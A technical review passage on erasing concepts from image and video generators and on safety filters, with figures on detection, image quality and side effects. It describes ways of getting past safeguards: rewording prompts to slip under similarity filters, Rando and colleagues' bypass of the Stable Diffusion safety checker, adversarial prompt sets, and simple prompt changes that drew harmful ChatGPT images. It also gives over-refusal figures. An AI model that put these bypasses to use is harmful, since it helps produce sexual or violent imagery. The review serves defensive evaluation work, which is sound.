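The effect of guidance strength, η, depends on the model. Doubling η from 1 to 2 on Emu3-Gen halved nudity under the Ring-A-Bell prompts, to 5.3%, but raised FID from 15.3 to 25.6. On Liquid, raising η from 1 to 4 increased FID only from 14.7 to 16.5, but nudity under the risky prompts was lowest at η = 3 and rose at 4. On Janus-Pro, η = 10 caused almost no loss of quality.

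The wording of the target prompt mattered even more. With the prompt "Coca-Cola logo", the logo remained in 4% of Emu3-Gen's pictures, but with a detailed description of its lettering and colours, it remained in 91%. Erasing nudity instead required a longer prompt that covered related meanings. Erasing several concepts is still difficult. On Janus-Pro, detectors no longer found the targets after one or two objects were erased, but found them in 48% of pictures after five were erased.

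### Video

A video generator passes information between frames to keep them consistent, which can bring back a concept that erasure removed from the opening frames. Fan's group tested this in Open-Sora, using videos whose first tenth contained no nudity. Nudity appeared later in 23.6% of them when erasure covered only the first frame, and in 7.2% when training extended erasure to the other frames.

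A correction that varies between frames can also cause flicker. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, address this without changing the model's weights. Their program first removes each word from the prompt in turn. If the shortened prompt is clearly further from the target concept, the program treats that word as a trigger and removes the target's direction from its vector. It then changes the guidance at each denoising step:

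prediction = e0 + w[(ep − e0) − μ(ec − e0)]

Here w is the guidance scale, ep the prediction for the adjusted prompt and ec the prediction for the target. With e0 = 0.2, ep = 0.5, ec = 0.4, w = 7.5 and μ = 0.5, the result is 1.7, versus 2.45 under ordinary guidance. The program calculates μ from the difference between ep and ec, averaged over all frames, so the correction is equally strong in every frame. It applies the correction only when this difference is small, to avoid altering the output for unrelated prompts. Oddly, μ shrinks as the difference shrinks, so a prompt that matched the target exactly would get no correction from this step.

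Xu's group tested VideoEraser mainly on AnimateDiff, a video model built on a U-Net. Recognition of erased objects fell from 77% to 3%, and of erased celebrities from 60% to 5%. Artists' styles were harder to erase, and their recognition fell only from 93% to 55%. Recognition of objects that were not targeted also fell, from 72% to 60%, and generation took 1.4 times as long.

These figures don't measure whether the videos still move. When Fan and colleagues ran VideoEraser on Open-Sora, the share of videos with real motion fell from 57.6% to 19.4%. VideoEraser still had the highest score for smooth motion, because nearly identical frames count as smooth. Their own method kept the share at 55.8% and left less nudity, so a method can reduce nudity without freezing the video. Tests of video models should measure the amount of motion as well as its smoothness.

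*CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more selective, because a concept appears gradually and in different places from frame to frame. It scales the correction by the product of three learned values between 0 and 1, which depend on the image region, the denoising step and the prompt. If the first two values are 0.9 and the prompt's value is 0.1, the correction has about 8% of its full strength, so an innocent prompt can protect a region that resembles the target.

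The target can also be an action, such as a punch, which no single frame fully shows. Methods that work well on objects may hardly affect actions. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) scores methods on Wan2.1 by how much they suppress an action. UCE scored 0.09 and ESD 0.33, while VideoEraser reached 1.09 and a method designed for motion 1.24.

### Starting from an uploaded picture

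Many generators can also edit or animate an uploaded picture, so the target concept may come from the picture rather than the prompt. If someone uploads a photograph of a person and asks for a new background, the face comes from the photograph. Removing the person's name from the model will probably not prevent this. UCE changes only how the model processes text, and the first stage of VideoEraser changes only words. Fine-tuning other layers may help more, but methods such as ESD train on pictures that develop from noise, not from an uploaded picture.

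Video erasure can also be weakened by the first frame. EraseAnything++ removes the unwanted concept from that frame and carries the result forward, but open video generators commonly let users supply the frame themselves, and it may already contain the concept. The main tests of EraseAnything++, GEM, FlowErase-RL and Obliviate all used text prompts, so they don't measure how serious this weakness is. A developer who offers editing should also check uploads and finished pictures.

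### How far the evidence reaches

Dozens of methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4 share the same test objects, prompts and detectors. When Grebe's group looked for methods to compare on FLUX, they found only two that were designed for it and had usable code, EraseAnything and EraseFlow. They also used UCE's public code and adapted ESD and Ablating Concepts themselves. Several popular Stable Diffusion methods did not run on FLUX. Autoregressive models have even fewer methods, and video researchers divide their tests among AnimateDiff, CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo, Open-Sora and Wan2.1. FLUX.2 has succeeded the FLUX.1 models in these tests, and Shakibania and colleagues cite it as a release that already includes concept erasure.

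Tests of resistance to attack are especially weak. Three of the prompt sets that Grebe's group used on FLUX came from attacks on Stable Diffusion, so a low score may only mean that the attack doesn't suit FLUX. In tests by Fan's group, EraseAnything++ failed against 23% of Ring-A-Bell attacks but 86% of ReFlux attacks.

A good score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a reason to try a method on a current model, but it doesn't reliably predict how well the method will work there. For erasing a named character, a closed-form edit of the layers where text enters is a sensible first attempt, since it took about 12 seconds on FLUX. Erasing nudity and gore will probably require fine-tuning. In either case, developers should run ESD as a baseline in the same test, because results from the three FLUX tests differ too much for their published numbers to be compared directly.

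## Guidance and filters applied while an image is generated

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and have the program check each prompt, steer the denoising and inspect the finished picture.

### Checking the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes little compute, but it misses misspellings and synonyms, and it blocks harmless prompts, such as "shooting star", in which a listed word means something else.

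A more flexible filter compares the prompt's vector with those of known unsafe prompts and blocks the request if any similarity exceeds a threshold. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains how an attacker can get past it by trial and error. If the threshold is 0.80 and a prompt scores 0.83, changing a few words may lower the score to 0.79 while barely altering the meaning. The attacker can use each refusal to work out where the threshold lies. The paper's own filter compares a prompt with whole groups of harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt seems harmful, the program edits only the offending part of the picture and returns the rest. The attacker then gets no refusal to learn from, and a user whose prompt the filter wrongly flags still gets a picture.

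Developers who don't want to train a classifier can use a free one from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the classifier accepts text and images and returns a flag and a score for each category of harm, so developers can be stricter about some categories than others.

A language model can judge a request in the context of the whole conversation, but it may also refuse permitted requests. OpenAI (2025) measured this for GPT-4o's image generator, using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With automatic blocking of prompts and pictures, 4.5% of the results were unsafe. When the chat model could also refuse, the unsafe share fell to 2.9%, but the share of permitted requests wrongly refused rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

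Rewriting a request may avoid some of these refusals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode in which a reasoning model plans the picture first. OpenAI trained this model to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones. Before any filtering, 6.7% of the pictures made in this mode from a set of adversarial prompts broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode.

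### Steering away from a concept

Stable Diffusion handles negation badly. If a prompt asks for a gentleman "without a mustache", the picture will almost certainly include one, as Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, point out. Users therefore put "a mustache" in a separate negative prompt. The usual method replaces the empty-prompt prediction in classifier-free guidance with the prediction for the negative prompt, en:

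prediction = en + s(ep − en)

In the running example, ep is 0.5 and s is 7.5. If en is 0.4, the result is 0.4 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 1.15, compared with 2.45 under ordinary guidance.

Koulischer's group analyse a related form, e0 − λ(en − e0). This is ESD's training target, so it also divides each image's probability by the probability that the image shows the unwanted concept. Suppose the concept is "egg", and the model gives one landscape a 1 in 100 chance of showing an egg and another a 1 in 10,000 chance. With λ = 1, the division makes the second landscape 100 times more likely relative to the first, although neither needed changing. Guidance of constant strength can therefore distort an image even when the unwanted concept is absent.

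Schramowski and colleagues introduced Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) in 2023. As Koulischer and colleagues describe it, SLD compares the prediction for the user's prompt with the prediction for a list of unsafe concepts at each location in the image, and steers the image away from those concepts only where the two predictions overlap. It can therefore alter a body and leave the beach behind it mostly unchanged. SLD repeats the comparison at every step, so the correction can start or stop as the image develops. Its milder settings make no correction during the first few steps, to preserve the layout.

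Dynamic negative guidance derives the strength of the push from a different goal. It multiplies each image's probability by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the image shows the concept. For the two landscapes, the factors are 0.99 and 0.9999, so their relative probability hardly changes. The resulting strength is

λ = λ0 · p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.01λ0 at p = 0.01, λ0 at p = 0.5 and 9λ0 at p = 0.9. To estimate p, the program starts with a low value and updates it after each denoising step:

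log p_new = log p_old + (‖x − m0‖² − ‖x − mn‖²)/(2σ²)

Here x is the new noisy image, m0 is the image the denoiser predicted without the unwanted concept, mn is the image it predicted with the concept, and σ² is the variance of the noise at that step. If x is closer to mn than to m0, p rises.

Koulischer's group asked Stable Diffusion for an English breakfast with "egg" as the negative prompt, and both ordinary negative prompting and their method, dynamic guidance, removed the egg. When the negative prompt described an unrelated skyline, ordinary negative prompting still altered a teacup, while dynamic guidance left the picture almost unchanged. But they tested only five prompts on Stable Diffusion and did not measure how often the unwanted object disappeared. The experiment shows that dynamic guidance changes other content less than ordinary negative prompting does, but not that it removes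 more unwanted content.

An adversarial prompt causes the opposite problem, because the concept is present but disguised. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, show that such prompts often make ep and en nearly equal. If both are 0.4, the usual formula also gives 0.4, which is the prediction for the very concept the developer wants to avoid. Their method, TraSCE, uses the empty prompt as the starting point instead:

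prediction = e0 + s(ep − en)

The result is now 0.2, the prediction for an empty prompt. TraSCE also adjusts the noisy image at each step to bring ep and en closer together, which makes this fallback more likely. It scales the adjustment by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two predictions and σ is now a setting that controls how close they must be for the adjustment to have much effect. With σ = 1, the factor is 0.88 at d = 0.5 but only 0.01 at d = 3, so the adjustment has little effect on most unrelated prompts.

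Jain and colleagues compared methods for suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in images generated from three sets of adversarial prompts and from I2P, along with the quality of images generated from ordinary captions. SAFREE, another method that runs during generation, removes unsafe directions from the prompt's vectors.

| | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | I2P | FID | CLIP score |
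|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.3% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 17.8% | 16.7 | 30.4 |
| SLD, medium | 92.6% | 65.7% | 68.2% | 4.0% | 21.2 | 29.8 |
| SLD, maximum | 23.2% | 52.1% | 35.8% | 1.7% | 28.8 | 28.4 |
| Negative prompt | 17.9% | 44.4% | 24.0% | 0.7% | 18.3 | 30.1 |
| SAFREE | 35.8% | 36.4% | 40.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 | 30.1 |
| TraSCE | 1.1% | 16.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 17.4 | 29.9 |
| ESD (weights changed) | 20.0% | 12.7% | 9.3% | 2.9% | 18.2 | 30.2 |
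| MACE (weights changed) | 2.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 16.8 | 28.7 |

A plain negative prompt listing eight words and phrases did better than SLD's strongest setting in every column. Violence was harder to suppress. On Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, the detector flagged 94.8% of pictures with a negative prompt, 50.0% with TraSCE and 40.4% with SLD's strongest setting. Jain's group used existing collections of adversarial prompts, so an attacker who designs prompts against TraSCE might do better.

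TraSCE also works on FLUX.1 dev, where it reduced nudity under the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 82.1% to 7.4% and raised FID by only one point. However, when Jain's group used TraSCE to remove one of ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2% to 55.8%. The new starting point addresses disguised prompts, but the formula still pushes the image away from the target even when the prompt is unrelated to it.

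All these methods depend on the generator's own representation of harmful content. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) uses a separate model, CLIP, instead. At each step, the method predicts the finished picture and uses CLIP to measure how closely it matches a written description of the unwanted content. It changes the predicted picture to lower this score only when the score exceeds a threshold. A school and a hospital could use the same generator with different descriptions.

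### Switching off internal features

A single neuron in the denoiser often responds to several unrelated concepts, so switching it off can damage all of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to split the denoiser's activity into more specific features:

f = encoder(x), x ≈ W·f + b

Here x can be what one cross-attention block adds to the image features, and f is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. If a picture has strength 3 for a nudity feature and 2 for a beach feature, setting the nudity strength to zero and converting the list back to x should remove the nudity and keep the beach.

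SAeUron trains autoencoders on the denoiser's activations and, during generation, suppresses the features most closely tied to the target. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Acupuncturist* that changing the activations directly can cause visible flaws. Their method uses the autoencoder only to prepare training data. It finds the cross-attention block most closely linked to the concept, records the block's inputs and outputs for a few prompts, and suppresses the relevant features in the outputs. It then fine-tunes the block to produce the corrected outputs without the autoencoder. When SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, generated images in a single step, the method's rate of successful removal was on average 36 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method.

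A correction built into the weights adds nothing to the running time. Xiahou and colleagues found that SAFREE increased the time per picture on SDXL-Turbo by 14%, SAeUron by 73% and TraSCE by 126%. They estimate the extra cost at $110 to $960 per million pictures.

### Checking the finished picture

Stable Diffusion's original safety checker converts each finished picture into a CLIP vector and compares it with 17 fixed vectors, each representing an unwanted concept. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the software returns a black picture. The checker becomes stricter when a picture matches any of three more vectors related to young children.

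The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered the words by comparing the vectors with those of many candidate words. All 17 concepts were sexual, so the checker did not block violence or gore. They also got sexual pictures past the checker by adding unrelated details to the prompt, which probably moved the picture's vector away from those of the forbidden concepts.

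Large services now combine several checks. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, classifiers first check the request. A multimodal model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies then checks all text and images sent to the generator, and finally the finished picture. To measure the checks separately, OpenAI generated pictures from adversarial prompts, had an automated grader judge them, and recorded which checks would have caught the violations:

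| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In the ordinary mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of violations and the image check missed 12.7%. If their mistakes were independent, 2.9% would get past both. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the two checks share some weaknesses, but using both still misses far fewer violations than using either alone. The filters caught a smaller share in thinking mode, perhaps because the rewriting had already dealt with the most obvious requests.

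OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a new check that analyzes uploaded pictures together with the prompt to detect harmful edits. With adversarial prompts, the larger of the two new models showed an unsafe picture 1.09% of the time and the smaller one 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. These differences are not statistically significant. The larger model drew a safe picture for 87.7% of the prompts for hateful content but only 10.4% of those for sexual content, where the filters blocked another 89.1%. Without the filters, this model would probably offer little protection against adversarial prompts for sexual pictures.

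If each attempt independently had a 1.09% chance of producing an unsafe picture, someone would need 274 attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one. A service can suspend the account long before that, but better prompts can raise the rate. In June 2026, outside testers reported getting sexualised and graphically violent pictures from ChatGPT with simple changes to prompts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026).

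A video service has more to check than an image service. For Sora 2, OpenAI runs classifiers on prompts, output frames and audio transcripts, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*.

### Who bears the cost of wrongly blocked requests?

Even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 96% of these and 1% of the rest. It blocks 96 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's users create 4 billion pictures a week. At that scale, wrongly blocking one picture in a thousand would affect about four million pictures a week.

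These mistakes mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles forbidden content, such as a nurse who needs an anatomical drawing or an illustrator covering a war. The company has a reason to be too strict, because blocking a harmful picture avoids a scandal and blocking a harmless one does the company little damage. OpenAI published no rate of wrongly blocked requests in its cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5. The 14.4% from the GPT-4o test is probably well above the everyday rate, because it comes from conversations designed to test the limits.

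False-alarm rates can be much higher with older filters. The Disciplined Diffusion paper by Zhang and colleagues cites rates of up to 99%, though a filter that blocked that many ordinary pictures would be unusable. Anyone evaluating a filter should test it on both everyday harmless requests and harmless requests close to the boundary, and report the false-alarm rate for each alongside the share of violations caught.

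### When to use filters instead of erasure

Filters are usually the better choice for a closed service, where users cannot remove them. Blocking a new concept with a filter doesn't damage the model's ability to draw similar ones, and a filter on the finished picture also covers edits of uploaded photographs.

Companies also change their policies on what an image generator may produce. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, its head of model behaviour announced in Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on real-world harm. A company that relies on filters can make such a change by adjusting instructions and thresholds, but one that had erased the content from the model would have to restore old weights or train the model again.

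For models whose weights users can download, erasure is a better choice than guidance or filters because it takes at least some work to undo. In Hugging Face's software, anyone can switch off Stable Diffusion's safety checker with a single setting, and a user can skip TraSCE or SAeUron by running the model without them. But a company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers can rely on filters, as the owner of a closed model can.

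## Measuring what was removed and what else was damaged

Prompting a model for a dog after erasing "dog" from it shows only whether the word still produces dogs. The model may still draw dogs when a prompt describes them without naming them, and it may have become worse at drawing wolves. A useful evaluation runs the original and edited models on the same four sets of prompts, with the same seeds and settings, and compares the images.

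### Four sets of prompts

A test should start with prompts that name the target, followed by prompts that imply it without the name. It should then use prompts for similar concepts, and ordinary captions to check everything else. *EMMA* follows much of this sequence for 206 concepts. A language model wrote its indirect descriptions, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. The table shows the results for 79 everyday objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasure, the values in the first two columns should be low and those in the next two high.

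| | Target drawn when named | Target drawn from a long description | Random other objects drawn | Similar objects drawn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 42.9 |
| Ablating Concepts | 83.5% | 78.8% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 45.0 |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 34.8 |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 34.6 |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 43.9 |

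MACE seems to erase an object almost perfectly when the prompt names it, but the object comes back in nearly a third of pictures when the prompt describes it instead. UCE does worse than MACE with names and slightly better with descriptions. ESD, UCE and MACE all damaged the model's ability to draw similar objects more than its ability to draw random ones. For example, models had trouble drawing motorbikes after bicycles were erased.

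Readers need the original model's results to interpret such a table. When *EMMA* described celebrities at length without naming them, the original model failed to draw the right person 92.5% of the time, so a similar failure rate after erasure is not evidence that the method worked.

It is hard to guess which neighbouring concepts an erasure will damage. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose 100 dictionary words for each target by their similarity to it in CLIP. After ESD erased Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon, the model drew a banana in 20% of the pictures meant to show one, down from 80%. These figures are rough because there were only ten pictures per word. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) show a case in which erasing George W. Bush damaged pictures of Tony Blair but not of Arnold Schwarzenegger. They recommend erasing each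 concept in a set in turn and testing every edited model on the whole set, which gives a table of 400 results for 20 concepts.

The concepts that almost any erasure harms differ between models. Bui and colleagues found that they were the bell cote and the projector in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the bell cote and the oboe in another model.

### When the detector is wrong

Testers generate thousands of pictures, so a program usually decides which ones show the target. Suppose it flags a share r of the pictures that contain the target and a share f of those that don't. If the true share of pictures with the target is p, the program reports

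measured share = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a nudity detector catches 80% of nude pictures and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. If erasure lowers nudity from 20% of pictures to 2%, the share flagged falls from 18.4% to 4.5%, so a 90% reduction looks like 75%. Even a model that never draws nudity would have 3% of its pictures flagged, so much of a good method's score may be false alarms.

Solving for p gives (measured share − f)/(r − f), which recovers the true 20% and 2%. But this correction assumes the detector works equally well on both models' pictures. An edited model may draw distorted bodies that the detector misses. If r drops to 50% after the edit and the true share is 10%, the detector reports 7.7% and the correction gives 6.1%. Testers should have people label a sample of pictures from each model and measure r and f separately for each.

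Detectors vary widely in accuracy. The celebrity recognizer that Moon and colleagues used is 98% accurate. For cartoon characters and artists' styles, they used a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), which was about 83% accurate. Style classifiers have particular trouble with generated pictures. In *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a classifier trained on real paintings identified the style of 85.4% of other paintings but only 56.7% of pictures from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0. Part of this gap may arise because the generator doesn't always produce the requested style.

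Even an accurate detector tests for only a narrow set of things. The celebrity recognizer can identify only about 2,300 faces, so it can't test the removal of a private person. A classifier limited to a fixed list of objects can score a ruined picture as a successful removal. For most of the objects that ESD erased in the *UnlearnCanvas* tests, the classifier labelled the resulting pictures "sea" or "trees" because they no longer contained any clear object.

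A further problem is that many tests of nudity removal use the I2P prompts, most of which don't lead to nudity even in an unedited model. Moon's group cite a figure of 2.8% for the share of I2P pictures to which a common nudity detector gives a probability of nudity above 50%. If that were the true share, 132 of 4,703 pictures would contain nudity. The detector in the example above would find about 105 of them and wrongly flag 137 other pictures.

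Moon's group used a language model to write about 10,000 new prompts for each target. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced unsafe content for 64.7% of their unsafe prompts, compared with 33.9% of the I2P prompts. The new prompts also changed how the removal methods ranked. Safe Latent Diffusion did best on I2P, where 16.0% of its pictures were unsafe, compared with 17.3% for Receler, a method that trains small add-on modules against adversarial prompts. On the new prompts, Receler did better, with 27.2% of its pictures unsafe, compared with 33.9% for Safe Latent Diffusion.

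### What CLIP score and FID miss

The CLIP score detects when a model has stopped following prompts, but it is a single number for the whole picture and may not reveal a missing object. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased "cat" with MACE and asked for a tiger on a rocky outcrop under a blue sky. The picture matched parts of the prompt but contained no animal. To catch such failures, they also had a language model turn each prompt into questions, such as whether the picture contains a tiger, and answer them from the picture. The answers show which part of the prompt is missing.

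FID converts each picture into a list of numbers with an image-recognition network. It then compares the averages and the spread of two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is a collection's average, Σ is its covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each picture is described by a single number, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose one picture in 1,000 should show a goldfish, and erasure shifts the numbers for these pictures by 10. The average moves by only 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the first term, so losing a single concept barely changes FID.

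Erasing a concept can damage related ones without making FID much worse. In *EMMA*, ESD improved FID from 42.9 to 34.8, but the share of similar objects drawn correctly fell by 20 percentage points. In tests by Moon's group, ESD worsened FID only slightly, from 13.2 to 14.5, but the share of pictures showing the requested related concept fell from 59% to 26%.

FID also depends on which pictures serve as the reference. Measured against real photographs, MACE had an FID of 13.3, almost the same as the original model's 13.2, while ESD had 14.2. Measured against the original model's pictures, MACE scored 4.6 and ESD 4.5, so MACE had changed the output about as much as ESD had. The original model's pictures are therefore the better reference for measuring what an edit changed.

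Removal can also change who appears in pictures made from ordinary prompts. *EMMA* measures whether pictures of "a person" resemble pictures of men more than pictures of women, and makes similar comparisons for ethnicity. In its main results, gender bias rose with ESD while the ethnicity scores fell or stayed level, although the paper states that both kinds of bias increased.

### Damage across categories

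Most tests check for damage among concepts of the same kind as the target, but *UnlearnCanvas* also checks concepts of other kinds. It contains photographs of 20 kinds of objects, each redrawn in 60 styles by a commercial tool, so every picture has an object label and a style label. Zhang's group fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and tested nine erasure methods.

Eight of the nine methods damaged styles more than other objects when they erased an object. After ESD, a classifier recognised 55.8% of the other objects and 44.2% of the styles. After SalUn, it recognised 96.4% of the other objects and 99.6% of the styles, though SalUn removed slightly less of the target.

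Narrow targets were the hardest to isolate. The researchers tried to erase combinations such as dogs in Van Gogh's style while keeping other dogs and other Van Gogh pictures. ESD removed the combination in 91.4% of cases, but afterwards only 4.9% of pictures of other objects in the same style and 14.7% of pictures of the same object in other styles were correct.

Erasing styles one after another caused sudden failures. UCE's accuracy on content it should have kept fell from 81.4% to 29.4% after the second removal. With several methods, later removals also partly restored styles erased earlier. A developer who handles removal requests in batches should repeat the whole evaluation after each batch.

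### Inputs other than text

Users can also supply a concept as a picture. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested two ways of doing this on ten kinds of objects, such as aeroplanes and cats. A learned embedding is a new word vector that a user fits to reference pictures while the model's weights stay fixed. Inversion runs the denoising backwards, from a picture to starting noise that would reproduce it, as some image editors do. The table shows how often the erased object appeared:

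| | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Picture inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture inverted with the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The starting noise carries information from the uploaded picture, so the inversion results don't prove that the edited models retain knowledge of the objects. A model never trained on aeroplanes might also reproduce one. This matters little for an editing service, because the aeroplane appears either way. Weng's group also propose a defence that replaces the part of the noisy image linked to the target with fresh noise. This lowered ESD's figure in the last row to 35.1%.

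### Subclasses, neighbours and stray attributes

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, examined related concepts more systematically. They grouped 79 everyday objects into 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and food. Prompts could specify an object's size, colour and material, each with three possible values or left out. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They generated four pictures per prompt with each model, then checked for the objects using CLIP and three models that answer questions about images. The four checks gave similar results.

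Erasing "car" should also remove red cars but leave buses alone. The last column of the table shows how often an attribute the prompt gave to the target appeared on another object in the prompt, for example a blue plant for the prompt "a blue couch and a potted plant". All figures were measured with CLIP on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| | Target and its variants drawn | Other concepts drawn | Attribute on the other object |
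|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

SPM erases with a small adapter, and AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the model against adversarial prompts. RECE removed the target most often and UCE preserved the most other concepts, but every method left the target in at least 23% of pictures and lost at least a quarter of the other concepts. Variants of the target still appeared more often when their wording differed more from the erased phrase. In one example, four methods removed "bird", but the edited models still drew a red bird. Concepts close to the target were damaged most. After the same four methods erased "blue couch", the models failed to draw a blue chair.

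Erasing a whole class hardly worked. After the methods erased "vehicle", 92% to 95% of the pictures for prompts such as "car" or "bicycle" still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% before. In nine of the eleven classes, at least 75% of pictures still showed the erased class for every method. For kitchen and indoor objects, 57% to 66% did. The specification is partly at fault, because the methods erased only the general word. A developer who wants no vehicles should list cars, buses and bicycles as separate targets.

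Listing more targets also has risks. Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one after another removed it more thoroughly than erasing them together, but for this comparison they report only how much of the target remained. The sudden failures in *UnlearnCanvas* are a reason to check for damage to other content as well.

After "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. Cross-attention maps showed that the word "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird, perhaps because the bird was the only object left for it to describe. The original model also misplaced attributes in about a third of pictures, so only the increase of 17 to 26 percentage points can be attributed to the erasure methods.

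According to the paper's limitations section, the study excludes fine-tuned methods, but the results include two, ESD and AdvUnlearn. Both had the same problems as the closed-form edits.

Amara and colleagues found similar ripple effects with a different set of more than 100 concepts, including objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, and pairs that often occur together, such as the sun and the moon. After UCE erased an object, recognition of similar-looking objects stayed at 82.7%, close to the original model's 85.0%, but the model still drew the erased object in 41.8% of pictures. ESD, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn removed erased objects more reliably, but recognition of similar-looking objects fell to about 65%. The losses were larger for artists. After Receler erased one artist, recognition of similar artists fell from 69.0% to 22.8%.

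Recognition scores alone understated the damage. After UCE erased "cat", pictures of related concepts scored 72.4 for freedom from visual flaws, down from 87.7. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also preferred the quality of the original model's pictures to UCE's. Adding similar concepts to the list of concepts to preserve repaired some of the damage, but as the list grew, the erased concept began to reappear.

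### Why rankings change

UCE preserved other concepts better than almost any other method in the tests by Moon's and Amara's groups, but it came last in *UnlearnCanvas*, where a classifier recognised only 39.4% of the other objects after an erasure. One likely reason is that *UnlearnCanvas* first fine-tuned the model on its own pictures, while the other two groups edited the public version. Results for Ablating Concepts also varied widely. It left the named object in 83.5% of pictures in *EMMA* but in only 7.2% in the CoreUnlearn comparison, which used different objects and a different training set-up.

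A method's rank also depends on the kind of target. In tests by Moon's group, the original model drew celebrities, artists' styles and unsafe content each in 63% to 65% of pictures. UCE reduced this to 0.1% for celebrities and 36% for artists' styles, but only to 60% for unsafe content such as nudity or violence.

Average ranks can hide such failures. Moon's group ranked seven methods on nine measures, and UCE came first with an average rank of 2.8, although it was sixth at removing the target. Only three of the measures concern removal, while five concern the quality of pictures or how well they follow prompts and one concerns computing time, so the average favors mild edits. The unedited model would rank second if it were included.

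Testing every method the same way would remove some of these differences. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs twelve methods through the same nine measures and records every setting. All but one of the methods start from Stable Diffusion 1.4. This makes their results easier to compare, but buyers still have to decide which concepts and failures matter to them.

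### A minimum report

A buyer or regulator usually has to judge one edited model for one purpose, and could ask the developer for:

- the exact model, method, settings, anchors and preserved concepts, along with every concept erased from that model
- results for the original and edited models on all four sets of prompts, with the prompts, seeds and number of pictures
- results for each concept, including the worst ones, and not just an average
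- a list of neighbours drawn up before the edit, including some that merely look like the target and some that the original model drew unreliably
- the detector's name and threshold, and its rates of detection and false alarms on pictures from the edited model that people have labelled
- a random sample of pictures, including some for prompts that name the target
- tests of every kind of input the product accepts, such as uploaded pictures and learned embeddings
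- results under adversarial prompts and, if the weights are public, after attempts to restore the concept

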